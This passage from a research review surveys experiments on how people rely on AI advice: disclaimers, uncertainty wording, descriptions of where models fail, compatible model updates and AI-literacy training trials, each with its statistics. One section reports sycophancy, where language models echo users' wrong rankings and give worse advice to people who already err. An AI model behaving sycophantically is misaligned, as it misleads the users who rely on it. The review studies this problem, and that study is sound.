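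The disclaimer didn't help participants tell good advice from bad on the bean jars. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as accepting it, acceptance of good advice fell from 80% to 74% and acceptance of bad advice from 61% to 53%. Neither change was statistically significant, and discrimination (d′) stayed at about 0.57. This resembles the invented user who became warier after a warning but no more discerning.

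The timing data don't support one possible explanation for the difference, which is that people can reread an argument about an LSAT question but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Of the three groups with an addition, the disclaimer group was closest to the control group in the time it spent on the advice relative to the time it spent on the first answer.

The LSAT result may also be a fluke. It comes from two questions, and the researchers made 36 comparisons across the two tasks, so one or two could easily have reached statistical significance by chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same warning repeatedly may learn to ignore it. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a permanent notice at the bottom of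 a chat window to help much.

### Making people think first

A designer can also get people to think about a problem before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such features cognitive forcing functions. In their experiment, people accepted wrong advice less often with these features than with ordinary explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also accepted correct advice less often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

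People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most from being pushed to think, so the people who most need the push may gain the least from it. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would also tend to reject the most effective ones.

The implied answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment also required extra thought. On the LSAT questions, they reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37%. Acceptance of right advice also fell, from 66% to 58%, but not significantly. On the bean jars, people had to do the final calculation themselves, and many ignored the advice. The share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. This fits the verification-cost account, because extracting the answer took more work than many people thought it was worth.

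Bo and colleagues point out that everyone in their experiment had to answer before seeing any advice, so even their control group may have relied on the AI more carefully than ordinary users would.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI could also lay out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. Benk and Miller (2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some got a recommendation, with or without supporting material, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The AI material came from GPT-4 and was accurate 70% of the time.

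Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, although people took longer with evidence alone (48.5 seconds per puzzle) than with only a recommendation (28.9 seconds). Here d′ measures how well people told real themes from false ones, not how well they told right advice from wrong.

The groups differed in how much evidence people required before saying a theme was present. All three kinds of recommendation lowered this threshold, while evidence without a recommendation left it close to that of people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because a study that measured only accuracy would miss it. In a criminal investigation, for example, this bias could lead to more false accusations.

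Whether the shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. People without AI had a response bias, c, of about 1.16, meaning they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The largest shift was 0.34, which still left people reluctant. If missing a theme were as bad as reporting one that wasn't there, and puzzles with and without themes were equally common, moving towards zero would be an improvement. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, so the result may not apply to trained investigators.

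### Effects on accepting wrong and right advice

Each pair of percentages in the table shows acceptance of the AI's answers, first without the addition and then with it. The two experiments by Kim and colleagues count every final answer that agreed with the AI's, while Bo and colleagues count only cases in which the person had first disagreed, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between studies. In the rows from Bo and colleagues, the only statistically significant changes are the drops in acceptance of wrong advice with highlighting and with implied answers.

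| Shown with the answer | Accepting wrong advice | Accepting right advice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that doesn't make checking easier | Rose on beer reviews and LSAT questions, fell on book reviews | Tended to rise | Bansal and colleagues |
| Highlighted route through a maze | Fell on large mazes, no difference on smaller ones | No separate figure; overall accuracy rose on large mazes | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
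| Chatbot explanation | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues |
| Source links | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half of answers | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% | Kim, Liao and colleagues |
| "It's not clear, but" on half of answers | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% | Kim, Liao and colleagues |
| Disclaimer, LSAT questions | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | Bo and colleagues |
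| Disclaimer, bean jars | 61% → 53% | 80% → 74% | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighting of uncertain words, LSAT questions | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | Bo and colleagues |
| Implied answer, LSAT questions | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | Bo and colleagues |
| Features that make people think first | Fell | Fell | Buçinca and colleagues |

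## Experiments that tell users where the AI fails

A designer can tell users where an AI is weak, rather than leaving them to learn this from experience. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this approach with 225 crowd workers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers plus notes on the kinds of case where the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

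The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide where its errors fell. Of the 30 cases each worker judged, 20 were ordinary, and the AI got 19 right. The other ten came from two weak groups of five, and the AI got two right in one group and one in the other. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. The notes appeared on exactly those ten cases, so workers didn't have to remember a failure rule or notice that it applied, though most users of such a rule would have to do both.

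On reviews and birds, workers with notes were significantly more accurate than workers without AI. On satellite images they weren't, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without AI. But the notes didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI's answers alone. The experiment had only about 25 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

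The notes clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. Workers who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes there, while those with notes did not. Cabrera and colleagues also report that people with notes relied more on the AI in the ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. They suggest that people see an AI as more dependable when they know where it makes errors. The evidence for this is weaker, because accuracy on the ordinary cases didn't differ significantly between workers with and without notes.

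The review task shows that people can know a correct rule for when the AI fails and still not benefit from it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is only 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed its answers in both weak groups and followed it elsewhere would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Workers with notes scored below the 73% they would have reached by always copying the AI. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. The woodpecker note was easier to act on because it named the two species the AI confused, and many people could tell them apart once they looked.

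### Accuracy on similar cases

A developer first has to find the groups of cases where the AI often fails. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to do this. The main model used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000, and it was right 80% of the time. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. It was trained to predict when the main model was wrong, but it was only 66% accurate and had 517 nodes, far too many to show anyone. Users therefore saw only a number for each case, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", which is closer to a confidence signal than to a rule they could learn.

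The 272 participants made ten practice predictions and 40 paid ones, with feedback after each. People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. The table shows accuracy with AI help and how each kind of information changed the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing only its prediction. The last two columns cover cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers chose these cases so that the case-by-case numbers gave fair warning in half of them and were misleadingly high in the other half.

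| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low numbers | Odds of following wrong advice, high numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
| Model's confidence | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

The accuracy figure raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by about the same factor, although the increases for wrong advice weren't statistically significant. Both case-by-case numbers helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones when the numbers were informative, and misled them when they weren't. The groups who saw these numbers did significantly better than people without AI, but made fewer than two extra correct decisions in 40.

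Behzad and colleagues argue that the decision tree helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence scores did. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice, and the confidence group was slightly more accurate overall. For this model, showing people where it had made mistakes had no clear advantage over showing them the confidence score it already produced.

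### Guidance about people as well as the AI

Knowing that an AI is unsure about a case doesn't tell users whether they would do better themselves. In the preregistered study *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025), displays of the model's uncertainty didn't help on their own. With added guidance on what people and the AI are each good at, participants more often kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

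Someone who learns that people are good at judging a certain feature has a reason to keep their own judgment when the AI disagrees about it. But participants could also do this because they had become warier of the AI in general, unless they still accepted correct advice as often as before.

Users also need to be able to connect a limitation to particular cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed a representative UK sample of 418 people an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Before starting, some participants saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. Others also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

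Compared with giving no examples, disclosing this weakness had a small effect on how much people trusted individual assessments. It had no significant effect on their overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences such as a general tendency to trust AI. The particular set of 15 lesions people saw had much more influence on how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. The match didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

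The disclosure was true but hard to use. Someone looking at a single photo can't tell whether a slightly different angle would have changed the result, so the disclosure works more like a general warning than a failure rule. A more useful version would tell people to take several photos and be suspicious if the scores differ. The experiment measured trust ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the disclosure would have changed how anyone relied on the AI.

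### Teaching rules through examples

These experiments gave users the information beside the cases or in a short introduction. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) instead used a short course to teach people when to hand a question to an AI. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages on topics such as music, politics and soccer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

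An algorithm picked nine teaching examples one at a time, each time choosing the example, and the group of similar questions around it, that would most improve a learner's decisions about when to use the AI. The algorithm was based on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar one they remember. For each example, participants answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw two contrasting questions and some typical words from the group. They then wrote a lesson in their own words. Their lessons stayed on the screen during a 15-question test, in which they could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer.

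Only 25 of the 50 people who took the course wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. People who took the course scored 58.2 on average, compared with 57.6 for people who didn't, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the course, because the group without it could see the AI's answers before deciding.

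People who wrote down the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the others who took the course. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the lessons didn't necessarily cause the difference. Even this group made poor use of the button. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so choosing at random which questions to hand over would have earned about 47 points on those handed over. People with the right lessons earned 53. They could still read their correct notes on where the AI failed, but they often let it answer anyway. Pressing the button may have been easier than searching the passage.

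### Finding the rules automatically

Since half of the participants couldn't put the pattern into words, the next version of the method did it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used it to help people spot traffic lights in blurred road pictures. It has five steps:

1. Record what people do. In this case, 25 people judged pictures alone and then with the AI, which showed how accurate they were and when they used its answers.
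2. Turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures have similar numbers and can be treated as neighbours.
3. Search for regions of neighbouring pictures where one simple policy, "use the AI" or "ignore it", would beat what people already do. Regions can't be too small or too large, and the policy has to suit most of the pictures in them.
4. Ask a language model to describe each region after comparing 15 pictures inside it with five outside. A program then finds outside pictures that fit the description and inside pictures that don't, and the model revises its wording.
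5. Teach the rules. For each region, the person judges an example and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the recommended policy, and the accuracy of people and the AI in that region. Lessons they get wrong come round again.

In step 4, the model first described one region as highways at night in various weather. After two revisions, it added the important detail that the roads were nearly empty. The captions it worked from mentioned cars only when there were some.

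Step 3 looks for the regions with the greatest gain:

gain = sum over cases of (loss from what people do now − loss from following the rule)

Suppose a region has 100 pictures. The AI gets 90 right, people get 75 right on their own, and people use the AI's answer for a random fifth of the pictures. Together they get 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 75 = 78 right. If people followed the rule "always use the AI here", they would get 90 right, a gain of 12. If they already used the AI for all of these pictures, the gain would be zero and the method wouldn't teach the rule, even if the rule was accurate.

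The researchers compared several ways of using the rules, with about 50 people in each group. They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, using GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, as the AI. Everyone with AI help first saw a card with basic facts about the AI, including its accuracy. The table shows the share of right answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
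|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| AI and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI, card and practice without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| AI, card and lessons on the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI, card and matching rule beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI, card, lessons and matching rule beside each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over the card alone. People also used the AI's answers more often (25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%) and decided faster. This is the best result for failure rules in any of these experiments. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the content of the rules, since ordinary practice with feedback produced no significant gain. But the lessons beat practice by only 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be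 due to chance, so some of the benefit may have come from practice.

The card also gave accuracy figures that users couldn't apply directly. It listed the AI's accuracy as 86% for pictures with no traffic lights and 62% for pictures with one to four, but the users' task was to decide whether there was a traffic light. The figures imply that the AI often missed lights, so the card could have included the instruction "Look again when the AI finds no traffic light."

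Showing the rules beside each case didn't help people who had already taken the lessons. They pressed the "use AI" button 66.5% of the time, far more often than any other group, and were no more accurate than the AI alone. They may have followed the recommendations without thinking about the picture.

### Failure rules for language models

The exam questions directly tested failure rules for a general-purpose language model, and the rules didn't help. The researchers had included exam subjects in which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong or weak, which made a gain more likely. They suggest two reasons for the result. GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain from ignoring it, and it often wrote in its one-sentence explanations that it couldn't answer, which was already a useful warning.

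The rules may also have been poor. In simulations where the researchers knew the true regions, the search method recovered them badly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Mozannar and colleagues found only a few small regions of error when they analysed a real question-answering model for their earlier experiment, so they simulated an AI with larger ones.

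*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier attempts to teach people about language models' failures had disappointing results. The researchers found groups of questions on which a model often fails, so the problem isn't a lack of patterns to teach. They concluded that success depends on better automatic methods for finding those patterns. In their user study, teaching helped people anticipate the model's likely errors but didn't improve the combined accuracy of people and the model.

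One possible reason is that participants learned where the model fails but had no better answer of their own. People in such tests usually can't look up the answer or ask an expert, so measuring only final accuracy may underestimate how useful it is to give them a rule for when the model fails.

Neither study tested rules for the ways people use today's chatbots. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and multiple-choice questions have a fixed set of subjects and an answer key, which everyday requests lack. There are candidate rules for newer models. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, most of the errors involved visual perception, which suggests a rule such as "check anything the AI counts in a picture". Users could easily recognise when that rule applies and could often check the answer by counting. An experiment would need to test whether they remember to do so.

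### How long a failure rule lasts

A failure rule can stop being true when a developer updates the model, even if the new version is better overall. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem with the assembly-line game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In the version described in their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers played 150 rounds, and the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some workers, the updated AI's errors fell within the old pattern. If the AI had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small ones. For others, the update introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right.

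Workers earned more after the first kind of update, which Bansal and colleagues call compatible, by analogy with new software that still works with old files. After the second kind, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to learn a new pattern.

The game's payoffs show how large the effect can be. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one loses 16. Suppose the old AI is wrong about the 20 blue squares in every 100 objects, and the new AI is wrong about 15 other objects instead. The table gives earnings in cents per 100 objects for someone who knows the old rule and for someone who accepts every answer.

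| User | Old AI | New AI, errors only on blue squares | New AI, errors only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines all blue squares | 320 | 320 | 20 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

After the incompatible update, the user with the old rule earns less than the user who knows nothing, because the old rule leads them to reject 20 answers that are now right and accept all 15 that are wrong. After the compatible update, the old rule is only slightly too cautious. It costs the user 20 cents, because they still reject five blue squares that are now safe to accept.

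Ordinary training doesn't guarantee compatible updates. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version of each model and 5,000 for the new one. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right. The new models performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a large change, so smaller updates may cause less disruption.

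A developer can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. If L is the usual measure of the model's errors, the developer minimises

L + λ × D

where D penalises errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much those errors count. In the experiments, a moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost more. These were small prediction models with a fixed list of outputs. Measuring compatibility for a chatbot would first require deciding which of its countless possible tasks to count.

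Chatbots change every few months, so their users may face this situation repeatedly. The workers in the game got feedback and could relearn the pattern, but chatbot users may not notice an update. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers tell users about changes to their models so that users can adjust their expectations. Cabrera and colleagues propose repeating the analysis after each update and publishing new descriptions. Repeating the method of Mozannar and colleagues would mean testing the new model on questions with known answers and searching for regions again, although data on how people perform alone could be reused for longer.

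Rules about the information a chatbot lacks should outlast rules about its skill. "The chatbot is poor at tropical fevers" may stop being true with the next version. "The chatbot doesn't know where you've been unless you tell it" should hold for longer, because a more capable model won't by itself have the missing information. A traveller who learns this rule also learns to mention the trip. But the rule can still expire, for instance if the chatbot gains access to the traveller's calendar.

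## Trials of AI literacy training

General lessons on how AI works and fails could stay useful for longer than a rule about a specific failure and apply to many systems, and some laws now require organisations to teach them. Researchers were testing such lessons before ChatGPT appeared. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how lessons on machine learning affect lay people's reliance on a model. In a 2021 experiment, they gave people a short text explaining that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. According to Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, this text significantly reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance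 and underreliance.

The 2021 text was close to a failure rule. Later lessons have covered more ground but given people less help with particular cases.

### Reading about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru got a less encouraging result. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. Both described ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips for using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

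The students then got eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. They could adopt the answer or reject it and choose from four others. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the longer text adopted 48.7% and the other students 55.9%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers of the longer text rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the other students, and this difference was significant.

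These rates suggest a change in response bias. Students leaned less towards accepting with the longer text, as c rose from about −0.51 with the shorter text to −0.15 with the longer one. There is no sign that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, d′, which measures this ability, fell from about 0.73 to 0.37, though the trial was too small to show that the lesson made it worse.

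Puppart and Aru's data can't rule out that the text made students more averse to ChatGPT in general. They doubt that it did, because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But if students had only become less willing to accept answers, and no better or worse at telling right from wrong, the observed fall in acceptance of right answers would imply a fall of about 21 percentage points for wrong ones. The observed fall for wrong answers was 7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, which includes the implied fall.

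Students who took longer to decide about wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of right answers. The longer text didn't make students take more time.

Students also did little better than chance after rejecting a wrong answer from the AI. They solved the puzzle 22 of the 69 times they did so (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. As in some of the earlier experiments, people who doubted the AI often had no better answer of their own.

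The researchers excluded five students who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This made the remaining readers in that group more careful on average, which should have made the lesson look more effective. Every group read a text, and students who read only about ChatGPT's strengths may have been more willing than usual to accept its answers.

### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer course in which pupils practised using a chatbot. The pupils, aged 13 to 15 at a French school, attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups on prompts, the instructions a user types. Each group got a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged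 the reply, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of these prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
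|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The groups differed significantly on all of these measures except acceptance of well-specified prompts. Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. But they were not significantly better at telling well-specified prompts from underspecified ones (a d′ of 0.53, compared with 0.28), so they may partly have become more reluctant to accept any suggested prompt.

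This reluctance did less harm than in the Estonian trial because the pupils could act usefully on their doubts. In the control group, answers scored about four points lower when pupils replaced a well-specified prompt than when they accepted one. The workshop group showed no such drop. Asking follow-up questions after an underspecified prompt was also associated with better answers in the workshop group, but not in the control group. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils more with acting on problems than with noticing them.

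The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. The main statistical tests accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for similarities between classmates, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

The analysis included 116 of the 162 pupils who took part, because 27 attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 didn't finish all six problems. If weaker or less motivated pupils were more likely to drop out, the workshop group would look better than it should. The two-day delay is also too short to show whether pupils kept their new habits. Accepting a poor prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer, and neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources.

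### What a system does and how it works

Both courses explained how language models work and gave advice on using them, so neither trial can show how much the explanation contributed. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested what such an explanation adds, with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on what an assistant does and how to use it. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it works, including how a language model generates suggestions and how the user's text affects them.

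Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five. They expected people who had seen the longer video to catch more of these mistakes.

Those people did know more about the system, but their finished letters contained about 0.67 standard deviations more errors. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

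The apparent harm could also have other causes. In a pilot with eight people, the result was the opposite. Errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the longer video and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but it could have affected the mistakes people made in their own sentences.

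The lack of benefit is easier to explain. Interviews showed that most people in both groups had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so many already knew about the problem. The longer video gave them no way to predict which suggestions would be faulty. Knowing how a language model works would hardly lead anyone to expect bad grammar, and the mistakes here came from an extra instruction the researchers had added.

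*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a more active way to teach how these systems work, in which people role-play a language model going through its training. People who did this rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group rated theirs. Such ratings reflect what people think they know. The Estonian students also said they had learned how ChatGPT works, but they didn't make better use of its answers.

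### Training people to ask for criticism

A lesson can also change the advice people get, because a chatbot's answer depends on what they type. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training against this problem with 60 people with little chatbot experience. In each of four imaginary survival situations, participants ranked items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking.

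After the first two tasks, everyone watched a video on AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 32 people, chosen at random, learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for critical evaluation, and request evidence. The other 28 got general tips on writing clear prompts.

Participants whose first rankings were worse also got worse advice from the AI. The more of their mistakes the AI repeated, the less accurate their final rankings tended to be. When participants had been trained on sycophancy, the AI was less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. But it still repeated wrong items about as often, and these participants' final rankings were no more accurate than those of the group given general tips.

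Both groups had learned about sycophancy from the first video, so the trial can't show whether learning about it is better than no lesson. It does show a difficulty for any rule about when AI fails. If the AI repeats users' mistakes, where it fails depends partly on what each user already believes, and people who know little about a subject may get the worst advice on it.

### Reading compared with practice

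The table compares the four trials that measured what people did after training.

| Trial | What people learned | Time | Assignment | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails, from a text | About 4 minutes | Random, 36 students | Rejected more right answers; no significant change for wrong ones |
| Clerc and colleagues | How language models work and fail, with practice | 2 hours | By class, not random, 116 pupils | Accepted fewer underspecified prompts and asked more follow-up questions |
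| Rismani and colleagues | How a writing assistant works, from a video | 9 minutes | Random, 48 people | Accepted more faulty suggestions |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | How to prompt against sycophancy, from videos | Two videos | Random, 60 people | AI copied fewer mistakes exactly; final rankings no more accurate |

The workshop was the only course in which people practised with feedback from real answers, and it produced the clearest improvement in behaviour. Practice is a plausible reason, because the pupils had rehearsed judging a reply and asking for more, whereas someone who has only read that ChatGPT makes mistakes still has to work out what to do about a particular answer. But the workshop also lasted far longer than the other lessons, and it was the only one without random assignment. On its main measures, pupils could also get credit for revising a prompt or asking another question,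 options the Estonian students didn't have.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to read about AI, practise with it, or have no lesson. The reading and practice would cover the same content and last the same length of time. Several weeks later, everyone would judge the same mix of right and wrong advice. If people varied as much as the Estonian students did, the trial would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice. Puppart and Aru tested 36 students in total, so the difference would have had to be about 27 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

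*Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) describes a large randomised trial with part of this design. Students in an introductory programming course got one of four kinds of lesson on writing prompts, and the lessons differed in how much active thinking they required. The same approach could work for lessons on when to accept an AI's answer.

Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a classroom trial that measured reliance more directly, with 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. Classes had four weekly 45-minute sessions on career decisions, with or without AI and with or without a decision procedure called TRACE. In TRACE, students define the decision, review the evidence, assess alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update. The TRACE prompts became shorter over the four weeks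 so that students would learn to use the procedure unaided.

After the researchers withdrew the procedure, students judged ten pieces of AI advice. Some were correct, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. A response counted as appropriate reliance only if it had a suitable action, a suitable final judgement and an adequate explanation. This is stricter than scoring only whether students were right to accept or reject the advice, because a lucky guess with a poor explanation doesn't count.

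The trial compares practice with and without a procedure, so it doesn't directly test whether practice works better than reading. Random assignment is an advantage over the French study, but each condition had only six classes. If 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, the 120 students in each condition would provide about as much information as 62 students assigned individually.

Xiong registered the trial on August 30, 2026, more than three months after data collection ended, and the registration contains no results. Xiong states there that the scoring key was fixed before recruitment, but a registration made after data collection can't prove that researchers chose their main outcomes before seeing the data. Dropout also differed between the groups. Of the 120 students in each group, 114 of those given AI and TRACE took the advice test, compared with 103 of those given AI alone.

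### Self-rated literacy and behaviour

Without training anyone, researchers can study whether people who already know more about AI use it better, but the answer depends on how they measure that knowledge. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people completed an eight-item questionnaire on AI literacy. The items covered, for example, whether they could use AI skilfully in their daily work, whether they followed ethical principles and how often they used chatbots. One item covered how familiar they were with AI's limitations, but none tested whether they knew what those limitations were.

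Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, asked 432 undergraduates in computing-related courses to predict the output of 14 short Python programs with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave misleading advice on six programs and correct advice on the other eight. Students followed 86% of the misleading advice and rejected only 2.4% of the correct advice. Their self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to how often they relied on the chatbot appropriately (a correlation of 0.03). The 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.12, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

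Trust had a clearer relationship with behaviour. Students who said they trusted the chatbot more relied on it less appropriately (a correlation of −0.42), and this relationship was stronger among those with higher self-rated literacy. If T is a student's trust in standard deviations from the average, the model predicts that each additional standard deviation of AI literacy changes appropriate reliance by

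0.92 − 1.03 × T percentage points

Higher literacy was associated with a gain of about two points for students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, but with almost no difference for those one standard deviation above. Pitts and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI may help people who are already cautious, but that people who trust the system may not stop to apply what they know.

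Students rated their trust after the task, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Students who caught the chatbot's errors may have trusted it less as a result. Trust would also probably do less harm with a chatbot that was wrong less often.

People who rate their AI literacy higher can also be worse at judging their own results. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two experiments led by researchers at Aalto University. In the first, 246 people who used AI to solve 20 LSAT logic problems scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings.

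Someone who overestimates their score could still accept AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, so this isn't direct evidence of worse reliance. It does suggest one way literacy could fail to help, since people who believe they are using AI well have less reason to check its answers. Most participants sent only one prompt per question.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI knowledge. According to Puppart and Aru, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both overreliance and underreliance. An overview, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), suggests that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. If so, a simple correlation could miss the pattern. But the undergraduates in the Python experiment rarely rejected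 correct advice, so novices don't always start out too sceptical.

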